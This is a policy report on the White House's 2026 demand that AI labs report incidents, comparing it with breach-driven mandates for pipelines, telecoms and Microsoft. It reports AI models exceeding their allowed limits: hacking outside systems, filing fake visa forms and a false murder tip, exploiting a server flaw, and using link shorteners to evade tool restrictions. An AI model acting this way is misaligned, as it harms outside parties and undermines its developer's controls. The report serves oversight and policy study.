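For more than two months after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the White House left AI companies to regulate themselves. Then Anthropic told the government that its models had submitted fake visa applications and sent a false murder tip to the police. A new White House task force responded on October 9, 2026, by telling every AI company that reporting such incidents was "not optional". Officials presented this as a mandate, but they cited no law to support it and named no penalty for ignoring it.

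### The September incident reports

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On September 26, Axios reported on thousands of AI security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour that month (ABC News, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The New York Times then reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

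A total in the thousands is hard to interpret because it depends on how minor an event can be and still count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, gives some sense of the range. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test or in training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found four cases of models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as severe.

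Anthropic was slow to find the fourth incident, though, an intrusion in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its July search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It noticed them in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A reporting duty would not have helped during the roughly seven months in between, because Anthropic did not yet know about the intrusion.

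### What six companies promised

On September 29, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and signed two documents. One was an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence, reports and websites, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Press accounts of the order mention no duties for AI companies. The order matters here mainly because government bodies set up that autumn have "super intelligence" in their names, where it just means AI.

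The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models promise "four layers of controls and audits":

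1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
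4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to Mascellino, they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless.

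The accord is a voluntary commitment, though Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

None of the four layers covers model theft. The first mentions cybersecurity, but only as an area in which a model might be dangerous. An auditor working through the list would check whether the company can tell when its model is hacking someone else, but would not need to check whether a spy could copy the model. In this respect the accord is weaker than the voluntary commitments of July 2023, in which a somewhat different group of seven companies promised security safeguards for unreleased weights. By September 2026 the models were far more capable, and the security agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of copying them.

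The omission makes sense if the accord was a response to the incidents that had just happened. Mascellino traces the wording about hacking to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and Basu describes the whole accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Free Press Journal adds that the meeting was also held because technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development to avoid losing control of it. Both concerns are about models misbehaving. Breaches therefore seem to have prompted a government response in September, and even to have shaped its wording, but the response was a pledge rather than a mandate.

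The participants disagreed about whether a pledge was enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also argued for working with AI companies over regulating them.

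### Twenty visa applications and a murder tip

A few days after the meeting, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials to advise on AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Three other officials help Clayton run it: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary.

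The task force had its first case within a week. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the murder tip on October 7 and the State Department about the visa applications on October 8, then contacted the task force on October 9.

The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. The company had set it to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the public can submit information about unsolved killings, and filled in the form as someone who might know something about one of the cases. ABC News reports that the police knew nothing of this until Anthropic called. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

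The Axios story that broke the news, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), describes the visa applications. A State Department official said a model under test had used the public form on the department's website to submit one application for a temporary visa in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

The same official said that nobody had compromised or hacked any of the department's systems, which is more precise than the word "breaches" in the Axios headline. The model filled in a public form with false information and got no further into the department's computers than any applicant would. The task force wrote of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. The episode still counts as a disclosed breach in the sense used here, because a model acted outside the limits its developer intended, but Anthropic's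 control failed and the State Department's security was not at fault.

Anthropic published its own account the same day, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorted the incidents into four kinds. Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
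- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it uses to fetch webpages.

The first of these is much closer to hacking than the visa forms are. Anthropic did not say whose server it was, but it said some of the cases involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. It judged that all the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the intrusions it had disclosed in July and September. It said most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

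Anthropic changed its practices without waiting for an order. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and began modifying its training to make the behaviour less likely, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Officials were particularly annoyed by the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip, though almost twelve weeks passed between the tip and the call to the police. According to the task force, Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September. Most of the delay therefore came before the company knew about them, and it then probably took a week or two to notify the police.

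California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and Anthropic might well have met a deadline like that here. To have warned the police in July, it would have needed to monitor its tests better, and a duty to monitor is harder to write into law than a duty to report.

### What the task force demanded

The task force gave Axios its statement on October 9. Its leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", then remedy any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and put safeguards in place to prevent the same failures from happening again. They told Anthropic in particular to be fully open with the public and everyone affected, and to provide them with "remediation services". They warned all companies that the task force would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective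 action.

Anthropic left the names of the affected organisations out of its report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because some of the affected organisations had asked it to. The public learned that the State Department and the Philadelphia police were involved mainly because officials there talked to reporters. A law on incident reporting would have to settle this conflict between public disclosure and victims' wish for confidentiality, probably by setting separate rules for what a lab must tell the victim, the government and the public, which the statement did not do.

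### Whether the demand was binding

The task force cited no statute, and Curi and colleagues noted that it had not made clear how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. The June order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, had cited two legal powers and threatened criminal penalties.

The October statement cited one source of obligation, the "memorandum of understanding" that Trump had secured with the frontier labs. This apparently means the September accord, which is a poor basis for the demand because none of its four layers has anyone report to the government. Under the fourth, auditors and internal teams report to a company's board. The demand was also addressed to every AI company, but only six signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, develop AI models but did not sign.

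The task force's members have stronger tools than the accord, though the October statement mentions none of them. Ferguson's commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and he could argue that a lab misled the public by signing the accord and then ignoring it. The Pentagon could write incident reporting into its contracts. Trump could invoke the Defense Production Act, the basis for the federal reporting duty he revoked in January 2025. His administration was asking labs for information with less legal backing than its predecessor had.

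A sensible lab would probably have complied anyway. Any company reading the words "will not be tolerated" would have remembered how quickly the government shut down Anthropic's best models in June. Like the defence contract terms in *AI 2027*, the demand put real pressure on labs but fell short of a mandate.

The demand was tied to a breach more directly and explicitly than any earlier federal statement about labs' conduct. The task force cited the disclosure as the reason for the demand, which it issued on the day Anthropic contacted it.

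But members of Congress had already introduced three bills on incident reporting over the summer. The task force was also reportedly going to recommend how companies should report incidents and how Washington should respond, according to *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026). If that was part of its assignment from the start, Anthropic's disclosure made the demand come sooner and probably made it harsher, but wasn't the only reason for it.

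The part of the statement closest to a demand for better lab security is its call for "concrete safeguards" against models that misuse other people's websites. A lab could fully meet that call by cutting its test models off from the internet, as Anthropic did, without making its weights any harder to steal.

### Why a harmless incident drew the firmer response

The White House used much stronger language about the October incidents than about the July attack on Hugging Face, even though the July intrusion compromised credentials and internal data. The October incidents amounted to a tip in a spam folder and 20 forms that nobody processed.

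One likely reason is that the government was among the victims this time. The task force's leaders began their justification with the government's duty to protect its own systems. Another is that incidents had been accumulating since July, and each new one made the self-policing that Trump had praised in September look less adequate. Curi and colleagues favour this explanation, writing that Washington was feeling pressure to act. A third is that the government had just created a task force to respond to such incidents, which it didn't have in July, and the task force had not yet done anything. All three probably contributed, but officials have disclosed nothing that shows how much each mattered.

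If the first reason is the main one, the scenarios may be wrong to assume that officials would immediately see the strategic loss from a model's theft and treat it as their own. The theft would hurt the lab first and the country's lead over China second. At least initially, it might not involve the misuse of a government website or embarrass any agency.

California law would not have forced Anthropic to report these incidents. The visa forms and the tip injured nobody, which rules out most of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The remaining kind involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but Claude misled the State Department and the police, not Anthropic. The cases where Claude used link shorteners come a little closer, because Claude evaded limits that Anthropic had set. But the state would also have to show that this materially increased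 the risk of catastrophe, which would be very hard. Anthropic therefore seems to have reported all of this voluntarily, and the government responded by insisting that such reports were compulsory.

Other labs might conclude from that response that hiding an incident is dangerous. They might also conclude that reporting one brings a public reprimand, a risk Arnold and Llerena had raised in July.

### A reporting system still to be built

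The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, this started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI, which would end around February 12, 2027. The members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on three kinds of risk:

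- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- "model control and accountability".

Theft of a model could fit under the first or the third heading, but neither mentions it.

The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan (2026) repeats in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Six days earlier, the same officials had called incident reporting "a critical national security obligation". If they had meant to turn the demand into law quickly, they would probably have raised it at that meeting.

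Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord. Michael was assigned to build the reporting system, which Stan describes as a way to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. So when the task force told companies that they must report immediately, the government had not yet built the system they would use.

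Michael's system could still be important if it covers every kind of breach, because it would then include the theft of a model's weights even when nobody is hurt, which California, New York and Illinois all leave out. The federal government would then learn of the kind of breach that is expected to prompt it to act. Labs would have to report such a theft only if the system had a legal basis, which the task force had not provided. Even a compulsory system would only require labs to report breaches, not to meet any security standard.

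A security standard might come from industry instead. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may allow the leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation that would write safety and security standards. Most American brokerage firms have to belong to an organisation of this kind, which can fine or expel them. But its power comes from federal securities law, and an organisation that labs were free to leave would have much less power over them.

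The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in early November to ensure that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). The phrase suggests that the task force will focus more on people who steal or misuse AI than on how labs protect it, which would be consistent with the prosecution of Linwei Ding.

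By early December, no order giving the October demand legal force appears to have been published, and officials are not publicly known to have punished any company for reporting late. The June order had drawn detailed legal commentary and a lawsuit. Lawyers had far less to argue about in the October statement, because it rested on no law that a court could interpret. In their opinion piece, which Yang reposted on December 3, Wasinger and Yang treated incident reporting as a subject on which the task force had yet to make recommendations.

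The timetable also makes quick legislation unlikely. The current Congress ends in early January, nearly six weeks before the 120 days run out, so any recommendation for a law would probably go to the next Congress.

### Anthropic asks for binding rules

The most detailed call for compulsory measures that autumn came from a lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation for frontier developers with five main elements:

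- mandatory risk assessments;
- testing by outsiders;
- evaluators working inside the labs;
- a government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

He opposed a general pause in AI development.

These proposals would give legal force to some of what the companies had promised in September, when Amodei called the accord only a start. Outside testing resembles the accord's third layer, but the power to block training goes well beyond anything in the accord. None of the five is itself a security standard, though a mandatory risk assessment could examine how easily someone could steal the model, and an evaluator inside a lab would be well placed to see whether its protections worked.

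Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That suspicion is fair to raise about any company that proposes its own regulation, since a large lab can afford assessments and auditors that a small rival can't. But the plan would also give the government a veto over Anthropic's most valuable work.

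In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments would continue. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

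Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is plausible of any single incident, since the October cases were minor and Anthropic had dealt with them by other means, but it is less plausible that the whole series had no influence. Anthropic had spent four months disclosing failures of control, and in August it had conceded that its security was not good enough for its most capable models. The Financial Times story about the labs' security reviews appeared on December 4, four days after the announcement, so embarrassment over the story can't explain the delay, though Anthropic may have known about the reviews earlier.

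The delay may do little to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate is little guide to the effect on security, because six weeks of work on access controls could make a model noticeably harder to steal even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

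In *AI 2027*, a theft alarms the government, which imposes security measures on a lab that wants to move fast. By contrast, at the end of November 2026, a lab was slowing its own training to improve security and asking Congress for binding rules, while the President's adviser argued against them.

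## Breaches in other industries that led to binding rules

The White House task force cited no statute when it demanded in October 2026 that AI companies report incidents. By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) already had the power to issue emergency orders when a cyberattack shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States in May 2021, and it imposed binding duties on pipeline companies within three weeks. Foreign spies later broke into American telephone companies and, in a separate episode, Microsoft's email systems, but neither episode led to a lasting mandate on the companies.

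### The Colonial Pipeline attack

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On May 8, 2021, the company announced that it had shut down its pipeline because of ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry.

TSA issued its first directive on May 26, only 18 days after the announcement. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), an official notice from TSA's parent department, the agency was responding to the attack. Pipeline companies had to:

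- report cybersecurity incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 12 hours;
- appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour;
- assess their own security, identify the gaps and plan when to close them.

The first directive gave the government information but set no minimum level of protection. The second, issued on July 19, 72 days after Colonial's announcement, was a full security mandate. It required companies to adopt specified defences, write a plan to limit disruption after an intrusion, and have an outsider review their security design every year.

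TSA could act this quickly because a law that Congress passed after the September 11, 2001, attacks lets the agency issue emergency security directives without consulting the public. Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it, and the board ratified both of these that summer. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) applied to owners and operators whom the agency had told that their pipelines or gas facilities were critical, so TSA also decided which companies to bind.

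The second directive comes closer to passing all four tests than any measure imposed on AI labs. It was binding, it required better security, and TSA had previously relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. The National Security Archive (2021), a research group at George Washington University, describes the two directives as a pivot in the government's approach. The only complication is that the official notice's stated reason for the second directive is a continuing threat to pipelines, with the Colonial attack as background.

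TSA renewed both directives in 2024, and a Federal Register notice still attributed them to the Colonial Pipeline attack. The renewed version of the first, TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024), was due to run until May 2025. TSA had already extended the deadline for reporting an incident from 12 hours to 24. According to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024), this matched the deadline for aviation and other surface transport. The attack also led to rules for another industry, since DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2022) records that TSA had issued directives to freight railways.

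### A reporting law still waiting for its rule

Congress took longer than TSA to act, and President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on March 15, 2022, ten months after the Colonial attack. Under the law, companies that run critical infrastructure would have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to concern over Colonial and over SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign discovered in December 2020 that reached several federal agencies through a supplier's software. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, three weeks before the signing, added urgency.

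But the act's reporting duties don't begin until CISA writes a rule to implement them. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that Congress gave the agency two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It later aimed for May 2026, and then for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10.

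One reason for the delay is the rule's size. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* reports that it would cover 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors. Many commenters on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding also made CISA postpone its meetings with industry in spring 2026.

The rule could cover frontier labs. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and the 2024 proposal would cover most organisations in these sectors that are too large to count as small businesses. It would also make a substantial loss of confidentiality a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt. If the final text keeps those provisions, a lab that discovered the theft of its weights might have to tell the federal government within three days, which California's law does not require. This would be only a reporting duty,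 and it would result more from an attack on a fuel pipeline than from any breach at an AI company.

### Chinese spies in the telephone networks

In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had got into American internet providers. The group infiltrated at least eight US communications companies in an espionage campaign that affected dozens of countries. The hackers may have spent months inside equipment that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. They mostly exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

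Of the three cases, this one most resembles the theft in *AI 2027*. A rival state secretly stole valuable information from private companies with poor security, and the United States publicly blamed China.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, responded in less than four months. On January 15, 2025, it adopted *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), which contains a ruling and a set of proposed rules. The ruling reinterpreted section 105 of a 1994 wiretap law, which requires a carrier to ensure that anyone intercepting calls "within its switching premises" has lawful authorisation. The commission reasoned that a carrier can't ensure this if hackers can also listen in, so the law must require carriers to secure their networks.

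The ruling took effect immediately. According to a later FCC draft's summary, carriers were unlikely to meet their duty without some basic practices, such as changing default passwords, limiting employees' access by role, and using multifactor authentication. Failing to repair known flaws would also seem to breach the duty. The proposed rules would have gone further by requiring a wide range of communications companies to write and carry out security plans and certify each year that they had done so.

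According to the consultancy JSI's *FCC Requires Network Security Measures and Proposes New Cybersecurity Requirements*, both measures were responses to recent major breaches of American networks. The FCC had already begun requiring security plans from some companies that received its subsidies, but the ruling extended a security duty to every carrier. Much as the scenarios predict, a case of Chinese espionage had led to a binding security mandate, though it lasted only a few months.

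### How the telephone mandate ended

The FCC adopted the ruling five days before President Trump took office. Two commissioners dissented, including Brendan Carr, who became chairman under Trump. In February 2025 three carrier trade associations asked the commission to withdraw the ruling. On November 20 it did so by a vote of two to one, according to *Wireless Roundup December 2025* (2025), and also dropped the proposed rules. The FCC (2025) had never published either document in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The comment period on the proposal was to start with publication, so it never opened.

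In its order reversing the ruling, which has the same title, the FCC gave three legal objections:

- The commission can enforce the wiretap law only through formal rules, which require public consultation, and it had not made any.
- Section 105 covers a carrier's switching premises, while the ruling extended it to the whole network.
- "Interception" means capturing communications as they travel, but measures such as stronger passwords also protect stored data.

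The commission also thought the ruling was bad policy because the duty was too vague for carriers to know which weaknesses to fix first, and too rigid because it applied to large and small carriers alike. The commission preferred voluntary cooperation. Carriers had agreed to repair flaws faster, review who had access to their systems, search more actively for intruders and share more information with the government.

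Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, replied that cooperation can't replace an obligation. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she called the carriers' promises "handshake agreements without teeth" and said the commission was reversing its only meaningful response to the hack. She had proposed refining the requirements through a bipartisan process with public comment, but her colleagues declined. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade associations welcomed the reversal because it let companies adapt quickly to new threats.

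The legal objections have some merit. The 1994 law was mainly meant to ensure that police could still tap telephones, and nothing in it plainly requires a carrier to secure every office computer. But Gomez has the better argument about the remedy. A majority that objected only to the vagueness and the lack of consultation could have kept the proposed rules, invited comments and written a clearer standard. Because it withdrew them too, the legal defects can't fully explain the outcome.

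The FCC still took action on China. It required applicants for undersea cable licences to adopt security plans, began withdrawing recognition from Chinese-controlled equipment-testing laboratories, and moved to revoke a Hong Kong company's permission to operate in the United States. Like the sanctions in the Ding case, most of these measures restrict Chinese companies and leave the hacked companies to improve their own security.

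### Two intrusions into Microsoft

In May and June 2023 a Chinese group read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Its targets included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The hackers had a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret number that Microsoft uses to certify that a user has logged in, so they could forge that certification for other people's accounts. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

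In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, published *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The board blamed the intrusion on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, judged the company's security culture inadequate, and found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board could recommend changes but had no power to order Microsoft to make them.

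By then a second group, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, had breached Microsoft. Starting in late November 2023, they guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication and used it to reach the email of the company's senior leaders and its security and legal staff. Some of the stolen messages were correspondence with federal agencies and contained login details.

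CISA responded with Emergency Directive 24-02, dated April 2, 2024, the day the board's report came out. The directive bound only civilian federal agencies, because CISA has legal authority over the security of their systems but not Microsoft's. It required the agencies to examine the correspondence hackers had stolen, replace any exposed passwords and keys, and secure their most privileged Microsoft accounts.

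Microsoft itself expanded a security programme it had started in November 2023 and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the board's report. The government, a major customer, could also have written stricter terms into its contracts, but no public order made Microsoft meet a new standard.

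In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, ending the government's main independent inquiry into the Salt Typhoon telephone intrusions. Ten months later, the FCC withdrew the rules that the intrusions had prompted.

### Four conditions compared

The three cases differ in four ways that could explain their outcomes.

| | Colonial Pipeline | Salt Typhoon | Microsoft |
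|---|---|---|---|
| Visible public harm | Fuel shortages along the East Coast | Little; telephones kept working | Little; email kept working |
| Agency with standing authority | TSA, under a clear emergency power | FCC, under a disputed reading of a 1994 law | None over Microsoft; CISA over federal agencies |
| Ready standard | Federal guidelines and recent CISA advice | A few basic practices, with the rest left vague | The review board's recommendations |
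| Lasting political support | TSA renewed the directives in 2024 | The FCC reversed itself after a change of administration | No mandate to sustain |
| Result for the companies | Security mandate within 72 days | Security mandate for ten months | Recommendations only |

Legal authority seems to matter most to how fast a government can act and whom it can bind. TSA clearly had power over pipelines already, so it needed no new law. The FCC had to interpret an old law broadly, which gave its opponents legal grounds to undo its ruling. Nobody had the power to bind Microsoft, and frontier labs are in nearly the same position because no federal agency clearly has the power to set standards for how they protect their weights. The Commerce Department might come closest, since it could try to attach security conditions to a licence like the one it required Anthropic to get in June 2026, but its legal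 theory would be at least as contestable as the FCC's.

Visible harm gives officials a reason to use their authority. Drivers who can't buy petrol want the government to act. Few telephone customers would have known about Salt Typhoon without press coverage, and the theft of a model would probably be similar, since the lab's service would keep running and the thief would have good reason to stay quiet. Still, the FCC acted after Salt Typhoon even though the public felt no disruption, so espionage alone can sometimes alarm officials enough to act.

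Having an existing standard to draw on helped TSA move from reporting duties to security requirements in under two months. TSA took its measures from National Institute of Standards and Technology guidelines and recent CISA alerts. An agency trying to do the same for AI could start from the EU's code of practice or RAND's security levels, so the lack of a standard is a smaller obstacle for AI than the lack of authority.

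Political support is the hardest condition to judge. The administration that issued TSA's original directives also renewed them in 2024. The FCC's ruling faced a harder test, a change in party control, and was withdrawn. It had also come from a divided commission in its last days under Democratic control. A mandate that both parties had supported, or that Congress had written into law, would have been harder to withdraw.

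### Breaches that led to no mandate

Three cases can't establish which of the four conditions are necessary. All three are famous American cases, and two are of interest because regulators acted. The conditions also come from comparing cases whose outcomes were already known, and other differences between them could matter as much. For example, TSA acted a few months after SolarWinds, when Washington was already worried about cyberattacks.

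An earlier campaign against pipelines provides a better comparison, because the industry and TSA's legal power were the same. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers working for the Chinese state targeted 23 American gas pipeline operators and got into at least 13 of them. CISA and the FBI published these figures in July 2021, the day after TSA issued its second directive. The government had known about the intrusions for years and had helped the companies respond, but TSA did not use its emergency power until criminals, with no known orders from a foreign state, interrupted the supply of fuel. Visible harm is the most obvious difference between the two cases, although ransomware had also become a much larger problem by then.

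A 2013 breach affected all three billion Yahoo accounts, and in a separate breach in 2014 hackers stole data on about 500 million. Yahoo's security staff knew within days that Russian hackers were behind the 2014 theft, but the company did not tell the public until September 2016. The Justice Department later charged two Russian intelligence officers over the theft. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Yahoo's successor company $35 million for misleading investors by not disclosing the 2014 breach. The fine enforced an existing duty, and no new federal security standard for email providers followed.
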